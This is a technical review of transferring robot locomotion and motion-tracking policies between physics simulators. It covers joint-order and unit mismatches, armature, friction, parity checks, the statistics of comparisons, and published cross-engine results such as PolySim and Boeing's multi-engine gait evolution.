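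Two ready-made models of the same robot don't necessarily match. *Towards Effective Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer via Sim-to-Sim Transfer on Quadruped Robots*, a student report, moved a walking policy for the four-legged ANYmal-C from Isaac Lab to MuJoCo, using NVIDIA's robot model in Isaac Lab and Google DeepMind's in MuJoCo. The front feet carried unequal loads in both simulators. In Isaac Lab the right foot pressed harder, with peaks of 400 newtons against 340 for the left, while in MuJoCo the left foot pressed harder, with peaks of 300 newtons against 275 for the right. The results did not show whether the robot models, the contacts or the dynamics caused the asymmetry. Comparing the masses and inertias of the two models would have narrowed down the cause.

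### Joint order

A policy outputs a list of numbers, and the simulator assigns each number to a joint by its position in the list. Simulators can order the joints differently. According to NVIDIA's *Transferring Policies from Isaac Gym Preview Releases*, Isaac Gym orders them depth-first, following one limb to its end before starting the next. Isaac Sim orders them breadth-first, listing all the joints nearest the trunk and then the next layer out. Both run on PhysX, so the order can change even when the engine stays the same.

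Take a two-legged robot with four joints, trained in a breadth-first simulator. It stands in a slight crouch with both hips at 0.4 radians and both knees at −0.8. The tester runs it in a depth-first simulator and forgets to reorder the list:

| Position in the list | Command (radians) | Intended joint | Joint that receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | Left hip | Left hip |
| 2 | 0.4 | Right hip | Left knee |
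| 3 | −0.8 | Left knee | Right hip |
| 4 | −0.8 | Right knee | Right knee |

If the second engine receives joint commands in the wrong order, the robot can fall at once even though nothing is wrong with the policy. The left knee straightens against its stop, and the right hip swings the leg backwards instead of forwards. The robot can't recover because its joint readings are also in the wrong order, and any correction goes to the wrong joint.

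The remedy is to match joints by name. If $P$ is the matrix that rearranges the test engine's readings $x$ into the training order, the correct command for the test engine is

$$a = P^{T}\,\pi(Px)$$

Readings and commands need opposite rearrangements. In the four-joint example, both happen to swap positions 2 and 3, so code that uses one rearrangement for both will work. The same code will fail on the ANYmal-C, because MuJoCo groups the robot's 12 joints by leg and Isaac Sim groups them by type.

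Some ordering mistakes are less obvious. If the list swaps the left and right legs, a robot standing still looks normal until something pushes it sideways.

Isaac Lab's *Sim-to-Sim Policy Transfer* describes a script that does the reordering between PhysX and Newton. For each robot, a YAML text file lists the joint names twice, once in the training engine's order and once in the test engine's. Every name has to appear exactly once in each list. The script works out the rearrangements and applies them while the policy runs. Its developers have tested it in both directions on two humanoids, the Unitree G1 and H1, and two four-legged robots, the Unitree Go2 and ANYmal-D.

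The script assumes that the observation lists readings from the robot's base first, then joint readings, so users with another layout have to edit the code. The mapping file contains only names, so it can't correct a wrong gain, a missing inertia or a joint whose positive direction is reversed.

### Units, frames and default settings

NVIDIA's guide also lists differences in conventions and defaults between Isaac Gym and the version of Isaac Sim that it covers:

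| Setting | Isaac Gym | Isaac Sim |
|---|---|---|
| Quaternion order | x, y, z, w | w, x, y, z |
| Unit of joint stiffness and damping | Per radian | Per degree in the user interface |
| Default angular damping of a body | 0 | 0.05 |
| Default maximum angular velocity | 64 radians per second | 100 radians per second |

A quaternion describes an orientation with four numbers. An upright robot's quaternion is (1, 0, 0, 0) when $w$ comes first. Software that puts $w$ last reads the same numbers as a half turn about the $x$ axis, so the policy receives the orientation of a robot lying upside down. Isaac Lab switched from $w$ first to $w$ last in version 3.0, so even an upgrade can cause this fault.

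Mixing up degrees and radians changes a gain by a factor of 57. A stiffness of 40 newton-metres per radian becomes about 2,300 if someone types 40 into a field that expects newton-metres per degree.

MuJoCo stores the linear velocity of a free-floating base in the world frame and its angular velocity in the robot's own frame. Many walking policies take both in the robot's frame, so the tester needs to convert the linear velocity. Without this conversion, the robot may walk well in its starting direction but go wrong once it turns.

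### Motors and timing

Most of these policies output target joint positions, and a low-level controller turns the targets into torque. A common form is

$$q^{*} = q_0 + s\,a, \qquad \tau = k_p\,(q^{*} - q) - k_d\,\dot{q}$$

where $q_0$ is the default pose, $s$ scales the policy's output $a$, and $k_p$ and $k_d$ are the stiffness and damping gains. The controller then cuts off any torque above the motor's limit. All these values have to be the same in both engines. With a higher torque limit, for example, a robot might recover from a stumble that would have brought it down in training.

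Engines also handle joint position limits differently. Yu, Liu and Turk (2018) explain in *Policy Transfer with Strategy Optimization* that DART tries to enforce the limits exactly, whereas MuJoCo lets a joint go slightly past them. Zhao and colleagues found that policies that consistently violated joint limits in Isaac Lab reliably failed to transfer to MuJoCo, so they trained those policies further before transferring them.

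A simulation has at least two rates, one for the physics and one for the policy. The student report kept both rates the same across engines, at 200 physics steps and 50 policy decisions per second. Simulators differ in how these rates are set. In Isaac Gym, a simulation step of 1/60 second can contain two physics substeps. Isaac Sim, in the version NVIDIA's guide covers, has no substeps, so to get the same timing the user sets the step to 1/120 second and has the policy act on every other step.

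The torque calculation may run at a third rate. In *A Framework for Deploying Learning-based Quadruped Loco-Manipulation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran MuJoCo at 200 steps per second and the control loop at 500 to match the real robot's timing.

### Armature

A motor's rotor spins faster than the joint it drives. With a gear ratio of $N$, it turns $N$ times as fast, and the joint feels its inertia multiplied by $N^2$:

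$$I_{\text{armature}} = N^2 I_{\text{rotor}}$$

*Impedance Matching* (2024), a paper on a jumping four-legged robot, gives a rotor inertia of 0.000072 kg m². The knee has a gear ratio of 9.33, so its armature is about 0.0063 kg m². Without armature in the paper's Isaac Gym model, a search over a wide range of gains found none that reproduced the real robot's response.

D'Elia, Zhan and colleagues (2026) show in *SKooP* that armature can determine whether a policy transfers at all. They trained the Cyberdog 2, a four-legged robot, to walk on its hind legs in Isaac Gym, where the default armature is zero. Zero armature caused failure in MuJoCo, so they ran their comparison at 0.005 kg m².

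They do not explain the failure, but numerical instability is a plausible cause. Suppose the software computes the damping torque from the velocity at the start of each step. For a single joint with inertia $I$ and time step $h$, damping then multiplies the velocity at every step by

$$1 - \frac{k_d\,h}{I}$$

With $k_d = 1$, a 5-millisecond step and an inertia of 0.002, the factor is −1.5, so the joint shakes harder at every step. Adding an armature of 0.005 changes the factor to 0.29, and the motion dies out. *FRoM-W1* (2026) reports a related problem in humanoid training, where light joints such as wrists oscillate at high frequency because of the solver's limited accuracy. It recommends freezing or removing those joints during training.

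D'Elia and colleagues then measured how closely the policy followed its commands in both engines. The table gives mean squared errors, in m²/s² for linear velocity and rad²/s² for yaw (turning about the vertical axis). Unless otherwise noted in a row, friction was 1.0 and armature 0.005, with no added mass or pushes.

| Test condition | Yaw, Isaac Gym | Yaw, MuJoCo | Yaw, MuJoCo relative to Isaac Gym | Linear, Isaac Gym | Linear, MuJoCo |
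|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friction 0.4 | 0.2795 | 0.6017 | 2.2 times | 0.0341 | 0.0245 |
| Friction 1.0 | 0.1719 | 0.5048 | 2.9 times | 0.0271 | 0.0231 |
| 0.5 kg added | 0.1656 | 0.2904 | 1.8 times | 0.0273 | 0.0257 |
| Pushes of 0.3 m/s | 0.1981 | 0.5325 | 2.7 times | 0.0320 | 0.0257 |
| Armature 0.002 | 0.1494 | 0.4826 | 3.2 times | 0.0308 | 0.0229 |
| Armature 0.005 | 0.2339 | 0.4986 | 2.1 times | 0.0406 | 0.0227 |

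None of these runs ended in failure. The yaw error was 1.8 to 3.2 times as large in MuJoCo, while the linear error was slightly smaller. Because the linear commands were zero, the linear error measures unwanted drift, not how well the robot maintains a walking speed.

D'Elia and colleagues conclude that the policy is robust and transferable. Their results support this well for staying upright, but less well for turning. According to the paper, the rows for friction 1.0 and armature 0.005 use identical settings, yet their yaw errors in Isaac Gym are 0.17 and 0.23, so differences of that size between rows may be due to chance. The difference in yaw error between the engines is larger and appears in every row.

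### Friction rules and collision shapes

Physics engines differ in how they combine the friction coefficients of two touching surfaces. When a foot with a coefficient of 1.0 touches a floor with 0.5, MuJoCo normally uses the larger value, 1.0, and PhysX normally uses the average, 0.75. Giving both surfaces the same coefficient removes this difference, unless the user has set PhysX to multiply the two.

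Some settings exist in only one engine. Isaac Lab's migration guide separates the properties that PhysX and Newton share, such as the maximum joint force, from those specific to one engine. It lists torsional friction, which resists a foot twisting on the spot, as specific to Newton. The lack of this setting in PhysX could affect how a robot turns.

A task can also have separate settings for each engine. In the guide's example, the PhysX version randomizes surface materials at startup but the Newton version does not, so changing the engine also changes the domain randomization.

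Collision shapes determine where contact forces act. Engines often replace a detailed foot with a simpler shape, such as a box, a few spheres or a convex hull (the shape of a tight wrapping around the foot). If the simplified foot is 2 cm shorter in one engine, the robot will tip over its toes sooner there.

### Observations and exported descriptors

Many policies take several past observations as well as the current one, and the test software has to store them in the order used in training. If it reverses them, a joint that is bending appears to be straightening. The software must also fill in the missing history during the first few steps the same way as in training, for example with zeros or copies of the first observation.

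Training usually adds random noise to the observations. Testers should add the same noise in both engines or in neither, because a policy that gets noisy readings in A and perfect ones in B has an easier task in B.

Sensors with the same name can return different quantities. Isaac Lab's old IMU (inertial measurement unit) also provided positions and velocities, which a real one does not measure. Version 3.0 renames that sensor and excludes gravity from its acceleration. The new IMU always includes gravity, so on a motionless robot it reads 9.81 m/s², while the renamed sensor reads zero. To match contact readings, Liu and colleagues converted MuJoCo's foot forces into the same yes-or-no signals that the policy had received in training.

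When a user exports a policy, WBC-AGILE, the software for the AGILE workflow, saves this information in an *input-output descriptor*. This file lists the joint names, the order of the observations, the length of the history and the scaling of the actions. The MuJoCo tool uses it to rebuild the policy's inputs and outputs. According to NVIDIA's *Sim-to-MuJoCo Transfer*, a new task needs no code changes. The user supplies the robot's MJCF file. The tool can record joint positions, velocities, torques and commands at every step.

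The descriptor prevents most errors in translating the policy's inputs and outputs. But the MJCF file comes from another source, such as the robot's manufacturer, so its masses, armature and collision shapes still need checking.

### Parity checks

Zhao and colleagues recommend a quick inspection of the model before any training, in which the user lets the robot settle under gravity, pushes it, and moves every joint to its limits. The same inspection is useful for the copy in the test engine, but it depends on what a person can see, so the checks below use measurements. Each check adds one more source of difference, so the first one that fails indicates where to look.

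1. Compare the total mass and centre of mass in the same pose. This isolates the robot description and reveals missing links or wrong densities. It does not show how the mass is spread, so testers should also compare the inertia matrix $M$ in a few poses. That comparison would reveal missing off-diagonal inertias like those in OpenArm.

2. Drop the robot with the motors off and no floor. This isolates gravity, the integrator and hidden damping. With semi-implicit Euler, the distance fallen is $\tfrac{1}{2} g t (t + h)$. After half a second it is 1.239 metres with a 5-millisecond step and 1.229 metres with a 1-millisecond step, so a 10-millimetre gap needs no further explanation if the steps differ by that much. Setting a single body spinning reveals angular damping. At Isaac Sim's default of 0.05, it loses about 5% of its speed each second.

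3. Fix the trunk in mid-air and make one joint follow a sine wave. This isolates the motor model, including gains, torque limits, armature, friction and timing. Going through the joints one by one also exposes wrong orders and signs. The wave has to be fast enough. For a joint with a stiffness of 40 and an inertia of 0.02, leaving out an armature of 0.005 changes the response to a 1-hertz wave by only 0.5%. It also moves the joint's natural frequency from 6.4 to 7.1 hertz, which a sweep through higher frequencies would show.

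4. Copy one state into both engines, apply the same torques and advance a single step. Errors have had no time to build up, so this isolates the equations of motion. In mid-air the accelerations should nearly agree. With the feet on the ground, any new difference comes from the collision shapes or the contact solver. The contact result needs care, because the engines let a standing robot sink to different depths, and a copied state may start with an overlap that the second engine pushes apart. Testers can use the same states to check the policy software, which should return almost identical commands in both setups.

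5. Record the commands from a run in A and replay them in B without letting the policy react. This shows how far the physics alone separates the two runs. Yu and colleagues did this with a one-legged hopper in DART and MuJoCo. The same random actions from the same starting state led to notably different positions and speeds. A walking robot will usually diverge as well, so the useful information is when it happens. Divergence before the first footstep suggests a mistake in the setup, and divergence at touchdown suggests contact. If the commands are target positions, the low-level controller still corrects some of the error.

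6. Let the policy control the robot. Zhao and colleagues suggest first sending a command of zero, which should make the robot stand in its default pose and would expose a wrong pose or offset. The full run then tests whether the policy's own corrections can absorb the remaining differences.

Even after a successful transfer, the paths in the last check will differ. In the student report, the ANYmal-C walked stably in both simulators, but over 25 seconds its positions in the two differed by roughly 0.4 to 0.5 metres in each horizontal direction.

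Fixed commands make the comparison more precise. When Zhao and colleagues ran a humanoid in MuJoCo with random speed commands, the error in forward speed had a standard deviation of 0.019 metres per second across ten 50-second runs. Lengthening the runs to 500 seconds reduced this to 0.003. A scripted sequence gives every policy and engine the same commands, so a 50-second run can be enough.

### Matching values or matching behaviour

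Testers can copy values for mass, gear ratio and torque, which have the same meaning in every engine, but not for contact parameters, whose meaning varies. For the resting block described earlier, a Drake stiffness of 265,000 newtons per metre reproduces MuJoCo's overlap of 0.37 mm at a mass of 10 kilograms. At 50 kilograms, the overlap stays at 0.37 mm in MuJoCo but grows to 1.85 mm in Drake, so no single Drake stiffness matches MuJoCo at both masses.

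The alternative is to match behaviour in simple experiments that do not involve the policy, such as the angle at which a block starts to slip or the distance it slides after a push. But adjusting engine B until its contacts match A's exactly would also copy A's errors, defeating the purpose of the test. Known physical behaviour is a better target. For example, a block on a gentle slope should stay still, whatever engine A predicts. Measurements from a real robot can also be the target, and Gu and colleagues used them to calibrate their MuJoCo model.

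Choosing B's settings by whether the policy succeeds invalidates the test. Suppose an unsound policy has a one-in-five chance of passing at any setting of B. If the tester tries ten settings and the results are independent, the policy will pass at least once 89% of the time. Nearby settings usually give similar results, so the real figure would be lower, but the bias always favours a pass.

This kind of tuning is common. NVIDIA's guide suggests cutting the controller gains to 30% of their original values if a robot is unstable in MuJoCo. The student report describes raising the stiffness from 40 to 100 to keep the ANYmal-C stable, and smoothing the policy's commands with a filter that responds over about 90 milliseconds. The robot then walked, but its controller differed from the one used in training. The report does not establish whether the physics or a setup error caused the original combination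 to fail.

In a less clear-cut case from Liu and colleagues, a four-legged robot's feet slid in MuJoCo even when it was standing still. Raising the *impratio* setting from 1 to 100, which makes friction stiffer relative to the push between surfaces, nearly removed the sliding and brought the velocity error at rest to zero. They warn that the improvement comes from unrealistically strong traction, not a robust policy. But a real foot does not creep on a floor with good grip, so the higher value may be reasonable. Testers could settle this by using a block on a slope to choose the setting, then keeping it fixed when they run the policy.

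When the right value is unknown, testers can report results for a range of values. *Energy-Efficient Arm Reaching for a Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) did this with a policy trained in a simulation where the joints followed every command perfectly. It ran the frozen policy in MuJoCo on 100 targets, with stiffness gains of 30, 50, 100 and 400. The policy did worse than in training, which the paper attributes mainly to the assumption of perfect tracking rather than the choice of gains. Any real controller lags slightly behind its commands, and the training simulation did not include that lag.

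## What happens to policies in engines they were not trained in

Once the robot, controller and task match in two engines, testers can compare the policy's scores. Published results range from almost no loss to almost total failure. In one humanoid experiment, the robot stayed upright in 98.7% of runs in its training simulator and 98.4% in MuJoCo. In another, success dropped from 96% to 4%. The two experiments used different policies and simulators, and they also used different rules for counting a success.

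### The train-test matrix

Researchers can collect such scores in a *train-test matrix*, with a row for each training engine and a column for each test engine. Each cell holds the average score of policies trained in the row's engine and tested in the column's engine, so the diagonal shows how policies score in the engine they were trained in.

The example below comes from *Can Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control Generalize Across Physics Engines?* (Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro, 2020). The task is cartpole, in which a cart moves left or right to keep a hinged pole upright. OpenAI Gym, a collection of standard test tasks, simulates cartpole with a few hand-written equations instead of a general physics engine. Each cell gives the average return, out of about 200, and its standard deviation over 100 training runs.

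| Trained in | Tested in Bullet | Tested in OpenAI Gym | Tested in ODE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullet | 194.8 ± 12.8 | 25.5 ± 9.8 | 13.3 ± 4.5 |
| OpenAI Gym | 18.1 ± 8.1 | 193.2 ± 13.6 | 75.6 ± 37.5 |
| ODE | 22.5 ± 8.3 | 118.0 ± 66.2 | 195.0 ± 9.5 |

Policies trained in ODE kept 61% of their score when tested in OpenAI Gym, but only 12% in Bullet. In OpenAI Gym they scored 118, while policies trained there scored 193.

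The share of the score that a policy keeps, $J_B/J_A$, is convenient because reward scales vary between tasks, but it can mislead when scores are negative. In half cheetah, a task with a flat two-legged runner, one set of policies averaged −452 in Bullet, where they had trained, and −1,985 in MuJoCo. They did far worse in MuJoCo, but the ratio is 4.4, which would mean an improvement if the scores were positive. The ratio can also exceed 1 because a policy never learned its task. One group of pendulum policies trained in MuJoCo scored only 17 out of 200 there and 105 in Bullet.

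Many humanoid policies learn to copy a recorded human motion, and researchers score them by success rate and tracking error. The success rate is the share of runs that avoid a defined failure, such as straying more than half a metre from the recording. The tracking error is the average distance between the robot's body parts and their positions in the recording. A global error includes drift across the floor, while a root-relative error measures only the pose. *SONIC-K1* (2026), a study of a small humanoid, averages tracking error over successful runs only. If the hardest motions fail in the test engine, they are left out of that engine's average, so tracking can look better there than in the training engine.

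### How many episodes and seeds a comparison needs

Suppose a policy succeeds in 90% of episodes in engine A and 80% in engine B. With $n$ independent episodes in each, the standard error of the measured difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.8 \times 0.2}{n}} = \frac{0.5}{\sqrt{n}}$$

With 50 episodes per engine this is 7 percentage points, so the 95% margin is about 14 points either way, and a measured drop of 10 points could easily be chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level, the tester needs it to equal 2.8 standard errors:

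$$2.8 \times \frac{0.5}{\sqrt{n}} = 0.1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = 196$$

The tester therefore needs about 200 episodes in each engine. Starting each pair of episodes from the same state can reduce that number. In the best case, where every start that fails in A also fails in B, about 70 pairs are enough.

Repeated runs are useful even when the starting state is fixed, because some simulators don't reproduce a run exactly. *HybridMimic* (2026), a study of humanoid motion copying, recorded 256 runs of its policies in Isaac Lab for this reason.

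Those 200 episodes describe a single trained policy. A claim about a training method needs several policies, each trained from a different *random seed*, the number that fixes the network's starting weights and the random choices during training. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the true drop from seed to seed, and $m$ the number of episodes per seed in each engine. The number of seeds needed to detect an average drop of 10 points is roughly

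$$k = \frac{2.8^2\,(\sigma^2 + 0.25/m)}{0.1^2}$$

If $\sigma$ is 15 points and $m$ is 100, the tester needs 20 seeds. Running a million episodes per seed would only lower that to 18, because extra episodes cannot average out differences between policies. With five seeds, the tester could reliably detect only drops of 20 points or more.

Real spreads can be larger. The ODE policies in the table had a standard deviation of 66 in OpenAI Gym, a third of the 200-point scale. At that spread, detecting a 20-point change takes nearly 90 seeds. Most of these policies still reached about 200 in OpenAI Gym, according to Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro, so the others must have scored very low to bring the average down to 118. Although all the policies had trained with the same algorithm in ODE, and nearly all had done well there, a team that trained only one of them could have reported either perfect transfer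 or none.

### Pendulums, cheetahs and ants in 2020

The cartpole matrix is part of a larger experiment in which Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro also trained policies to balance one-link and two-link pendulums on a cart, and to run as a half cheetah or a four-legged "ant". Each of these four tasks had a MuJoCo and a Bullet version. For every task, algorithm and engine they trained 100 policies, one per seed, and ran each policy 100 times in every version of the task. The networks were small, with two layers of 64 units, and the training settings were the same throughout.

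Policies moved from MuJoCo to Bullet much better than from Bullet to MuJoCo:

| Task and algorithm | Bullet policies in Bullet | Bullet policies in MuJoCo | MuJoCo policies in MuJoCo | MuJoCo policies in Bullet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, TD3 | 182 | 2 | 199 | 112 |
| Pendulum, SAC | 153 | 2 | 199 | 130 |
| Double pendulum, DDPG | 1,488 | 112 | 1,762 | 401 |
| Double pendulum, PPO | 1,855 | 95 | 1,709 | 1,141 |
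| Ant, TD3 | 2,012 | −1,407 | 600 | 345 |
| Ant, SAC | 956 | −155 | 138 | 448 |

The paper concludes that MuJoCo is the best engine to transfer from. The scores support this for the versions of the tasks it used, but they are weaker evidence about the engines, because the experiment used existing implementations of each task and the paper describes no checks that masses, motor forces, time steps and observations matched. In cartpole, the Bullet policies' scores dropped from 195 to 13 in ODE. Nothing in that task touches the floor, and engines compute contact-free motion in much the same way, so a mismatch between the two versions of the task is a more likely cause than the physics.

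The ant has a known mismatch, in that most of its observations are dummy variables in the Bullet version and real readings in the MuJoCo version. If a dummy is always zero, training never adjusts the network weights attached to it, and they keep their random starting values. When the policy is moved to MuJoCo, those inputs become nonzero and the untrained weights pass meaningless signals into the network. A policy moved from MuJoCo to Bullet loses information but doesn't receive signals it never learned to handle. The ant results could therefore depend on the direction of transfer even if both engines computed identical motion.

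The half-cheetah policies trained in MuJoCo had negative average returns in both engines, so they had not learned to run properly. Their scores were similar in the two engines, but this does not show that they transferred well, because they had little skill to lose.

### Fourteen humanoid motions in four simulators

*PolySim* applies the same method to a much harder problem. It trained a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid to copy 14 human motions, graded easy, medium or hard. Training ran for 10,000 to 20,000 iterations in Isaac Gym, Isaac Sim or Genesis. MuJoCo was the *held-out* engine, meaning no policy trained in it. The main test used no domain randomization, so that any benefit would have to come from the choice of engines. A run failed if the average position error of the robot's body parts ever exceeded half a metre.

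| Trained in | Isaac Gym | Isaac Sim | Genesis | MuJoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac Gym | 100% | 32.1% | 22.9% | 50.0% |
| Isaac Sim | 14.3% | 95.7% | 60.0% | 3.6% |
| Genesis | 4.3% | 72.1% | 100% | 12.1% |

Success rates averaged 99% in the simulator where a policy was trained and 30% in the others. Isaac Gym and Isaac Sim both use PhysX, yet policies trained in Isaac Gym succeeded in only 32.1% of runs in Isaac Sim, and policies trained in Isaac Sim succeeded in 14.3% of runs in Isaac Gym. Policies trained in Isaac Sim did better in Genesis, which has its own solvers, than in Isaac Gym. Policies trained in Genesis succeeded in 72.1% of runs in Isaac Sim but only 4.3% in Isaac Gym.

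The engine does not seem to be the deciding factor, because the two PhysX simulators were not the most alike. The pattern suggests that Isaac Sim and Genesis shared something else, perhaps a motor or joint setting. *PolySim*'s software translates a single description of the robot, its controller gains, friction and time step into each simulator's own options, but the paper reports no checks that the resulting set-ups match. The matrix therefore compares complete simulator set-ups, of which the engine is only one part.

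In MuJoCo, the Isaac Sim policies succeeded far less often than the Isaac Gym policies but had a lower global tracking error, 175 mm against 214 mm. The paper does not explain this. One possible reason is that a failed run ends early, so it contributes only the moments before the error became large.

Leaving out domain randomization probably made the drops larger than a typical team would see. In a smaller test on a single motion, labelled Kobe, *PolySim* included policies trained with randomization. The one trained in Isaac Gym succeeded in every run in Genesis and in 10% of runs in MuJoCo, so a team that tested it only in Genesis would have approved it.

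### Humanoid scores from 2025 and 2026

Other recent papers report scores from both the training simulator and MuJoCo. In *From Language to Locomotion*, Li, Chi and colleagues (2025) trained humanoids in Isaac Gym to perform motions described in words. They compared a simpler network with a diffusion policy, which produces each action by gradually removing noise from a random starting value. The table shows their results for two collections of motions alongside those for the small humanoid.

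| Policy and test | Training simulator | MuJoCo | Points lost | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SONIC-K1*, staying upright | 98.7% | 98.4% | 0.3 | 99.7% |
| Li and colleagues, diffusion, HumanML motions | 97% | 74% | 23 | 76% |
| Li and colleagues, simpler network, HumanML motions | 92% | 64% | 28 | 70% |
| Li and colleagues, diffusion, Kungfu motions | 72% | 57% | 15 | 79% |
| Li and colleagues, simpler network, Kungfu motions | 66% | 51% | 15 | 77% |

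The Kungfu motions lost fewer points than the HumanML motions, mostly because their scores were lower to begin with. The two sets kept much closer percentages of their original scores. The diffusion policy stayed ahead of the other method in MuJoCo, and its lead grew from 5 points to 10 on HumanML and remained at 6 on Kungfu. A second version of the diffusion policy was 1 point ahead of the first on HumanML in Isaac Gym and 2 points behind in MuJoCo, but differences this small don't mean much without many more runs than most papers report.

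The result for the small humanoid is precise because it covers 1,985 motion clips that the policy had not trained on. The loss of 0.3 points amounts to about six clips. But the test for staying upright is lenient, since the robot's root (usually the pelvis) only has to stay within 25 cm of the right height and within 1 radian (57 degrees) of the right orientation. Under a stricter rule that also limits errors in foot position, success in the training simulator was 93.1%. That is more than 5 points lower, a much larger drop than changing the simulator caused.

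*GLoRI* (2026) trained a policy in Isaac Gym to handle objects and tested it in MuJoCo, where it completed 97.0% of familiar motions and 93.9% of new ones. Its global error was 4.2 cm on familiar motions and 7.5 cm on new ones. Because all these results come from MuJoCo, the differences measure how well the policy copes with new motions. Measuring the effect of the engine would require testing the same motions in both simulators.

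Some papers give no scores for the second engine. *GBC* (Yao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) shows pictures of two humanoids walking and copying motions in MuJoCo and concludes that the policy is not overfitted to Isaac Sim. The pictures show that the policies still work, but a 2-point drop in success rate would look much the same as a 20-point drop. Yao and colleagues had to leave out a third robot because official conversion tools could not produce a reliable MuJoCo model of it.

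### Evolving gaits in several engines

A policy that does badly in a second engine might do better if it were also trained in that engine. This idea is older than the current humanoid work. *Design of a Physics Abstraction Layer* (Boeing, 2009) describes software that could run one robot model in many engines. Boeing used it with a genetic algorithm to evolve walking gaits for a 35-centimetre biped. A genetic algorithm tests a population of candidate controllers, then combines and alters the best ones to make the next generation.

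Each gait ran in four engines. If the robot fell in any of them, the gait scored zero and skipped the remaining engines. Otherwise its total was the sum of its four scores, after Boeing rescaled each engine's scores by their average and spread in the previous generation. Without rescaling, Novodex, which later became PhysX, would have dominated the sum because its raw scores were consistently higher than ODE's.

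Boeing then tried the gaits on the physical robot. All eight gaits evolved in several engines walked, and six were about as good as a gait designed by hand. Of the eight evolved in a single engine, only two worked, and one of those sometimes managed half a step, which Boeing attributed to luck. Even if both count as successes, a difference this large would arise by chance less than once in a hundred such experiments. The best single-engine gait outperformed one of the multi-engine gaits, so training in several engines made a gait more likely to work but not necessarily better.

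Two engines took 1.8 times as much computation time as one, and five took about 4.5 times as much. Even five engines needed less than a fifth of the computation that Boeing had used with a single high-fidelity simulator on an earlier version of the robot. There, two of four gaits worked, and the best averaged 4.1 steps before the robot fell.

In a second experiment, an underwater vehicle had to follow a swimming-pool wall at a distance of 1 metre. Three controllers, each evolved with a single simulator and fluid model, failed in the pool. A controller evolved with two kinds of fluid model, one of which represents water as moving particles, followed the wall in five trials. Controllers transferred between engines that used the same kind of fluid model, but Boeing found that this did not make them work in real water, so the improvement came from using different kinds of fluid model rather than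 more engines.

Boeing and Bräunl later presented the method at a robotics conference, in *Leveraging multiple simulators for crossing the reality gap* (2012). They tested their controllers on real machines, so they did not need to hold an engine out of training. Most later teams test on hardware much less often, and a held-out engine gives them a cheaper check.

### Joint and sequential training

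*PolySim* brings the idea to reinforcement learning. Several simulators run at the same time as separate programs, each with its own group of robots. A central program gathers their experience into one batch and uses it to update a single policy. With engine $i$ supplying a share $w_i$ of the experience, training maximises

$$\sum_i w_i J_i(\pi) = J_R(\pi) + \sum_i w_i e_i(\pi)$$

where $J_R$ is again the score on the real robot and $e_i$ is what engine $i$ gets wrong about the policy. An exploit that works in only one of three equally weighted engines earns a third of its usual bonus, and it may cost reward in the other two. This is more forgiving than Boeing's rule, under which a fall in any engine cancelled the whole score.

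Joint training in Isaac Gym, Isaac Sim and Genesis produced a success rate of 56.4% in MuJoCo. The size of the gain depends on the baseline:

| Policies trained only in | Success in MuJoCo | Gain from joint training |
|---|---|---|
| Isaac Sim | 3.6% | 52.8 points |
| Genesis | 12.1% | 44.3 points |
| Isaac Gym | 50.0% | 6.4 points |

The first gain in the abstract of *PolySim*, 52.8%, is a difference in percentage points over the weakest baseline. The gain over the best single simulator is only 6.4 points. The paper does not state the number of runs, but all its success rates fit whole numbers of successes out of 140 runs, which would be ten runs of each motion. If so, 6.4 points is nine more successful runs, fewer than the ten gained by going from always failing one motion to always performing it. The 95% confidence interval for the gain would then run from about −5 to 18 points, and the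 true uncertainty is larger because repeated runs of one motion tend to succeed or fail together. The paper does not report variation across seeds.

Joint training can reasonably be defended even if it only matches training in the best single simulator, because a team can't know in advance which simulator that will be. If this team had trained only in Isaac Sim, nearly every run in MuJoCo would have failed. This defence holds only if the team chose its training simulators without looking at the MuJoCo scores.

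Training in more simulators did not always help. Policies trained jointly in Isaac Sim and Genesis succeeded in 10.0% of MuJoCo runs, slightly less than the 12.1% for policies trained in Genesis alone. In Isaac Gym, the jointly trained policies did much better, succeeding in 40.0% of runs, compared with 14.3% and 4.3% for policies trained in only one of the two simulators. *PolySim* cites this result as evidence that joint training achieves more than the sum of what each simulator achieves alone, but the MuJoCo result is evidence that this does not hold in general.

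Effects in the training simulators were also mixed. Training in Genesis as well as Isaac Gym left success in Isaac Gym at 100% and cut the global error from 140 to 109 mm, but the root-relative error rose from 50 to 52 mm. Adding both Genesis and Isaac Sim reduced success in Isaac Gym to 92.9%.

On the Kobe motion, the policy trained jointly in all three simulators succeeded in every MuJoCo run. The randomized single-simulator policies and a policy trained jointly in only Isaac Gym and Isaac Sim each succeeded in 10% of runs. For this motion, adding the third simulator worked better than randomizing parameters, but a convincing comparison would cover all 14 motions.

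Training in all three simulators together runs at about the speed of the slowest one. An iteration took 2.1 seconds in Isaac Gym, 4.7 in Genesis and 5.0 with all three. At those speeds, a run of 20,000 iterations would take about 12 hours in Isaac Gym alone and 28 with all three.

A simpler approach, *sequential training*, is to train in one simulator and then continue in the next. On five motions, it improved success by only 3.5% in Isaac Sim and 4.9% in Genesis when those were the unseen simulators, and it lowered success in Isaac Gym and MuJoCo. In Isaac Gym, policies trained in three simulators in turn did 10.7% worse than those trained in two, although the policies had already trained there. *PolySim* attributes this to *catastrophic forgetting*, in which new training overwrites what a network learned earlier. Joint training avoids the problem because every update has to work for all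 the simulators at once.

Policies trained jointly in several combinations of simulators also ran successfully on a real G1. These policies were also trained with parameter randomization, and the paper doesn't report the number of trials or compare them with a policy trained in a single simulator, so the demonstration doesn't show how much of the success came from joint training and how much from randomization.

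### A theorem about mixing engines

*PolySim* also presents a proof that a mixture of engines has a smaller sim-to-real gap than any single engine. It describes engine $i$ by a transition rule $T_i$, which gives the next state for every state and action, and describes reality by a rule $T_0$. The gap of an engine is the largest difference, over all the policies considered, between a policy's score in the engine and its score in reality:

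$$G_i = \sup_{\pi} \big| J_{T_i}(\pi) - J_{T_0}(\pi) \big|$$

The proof first places an upper limit on this gap:

$$G_i \le \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\, L_V\, \Delta_i$$

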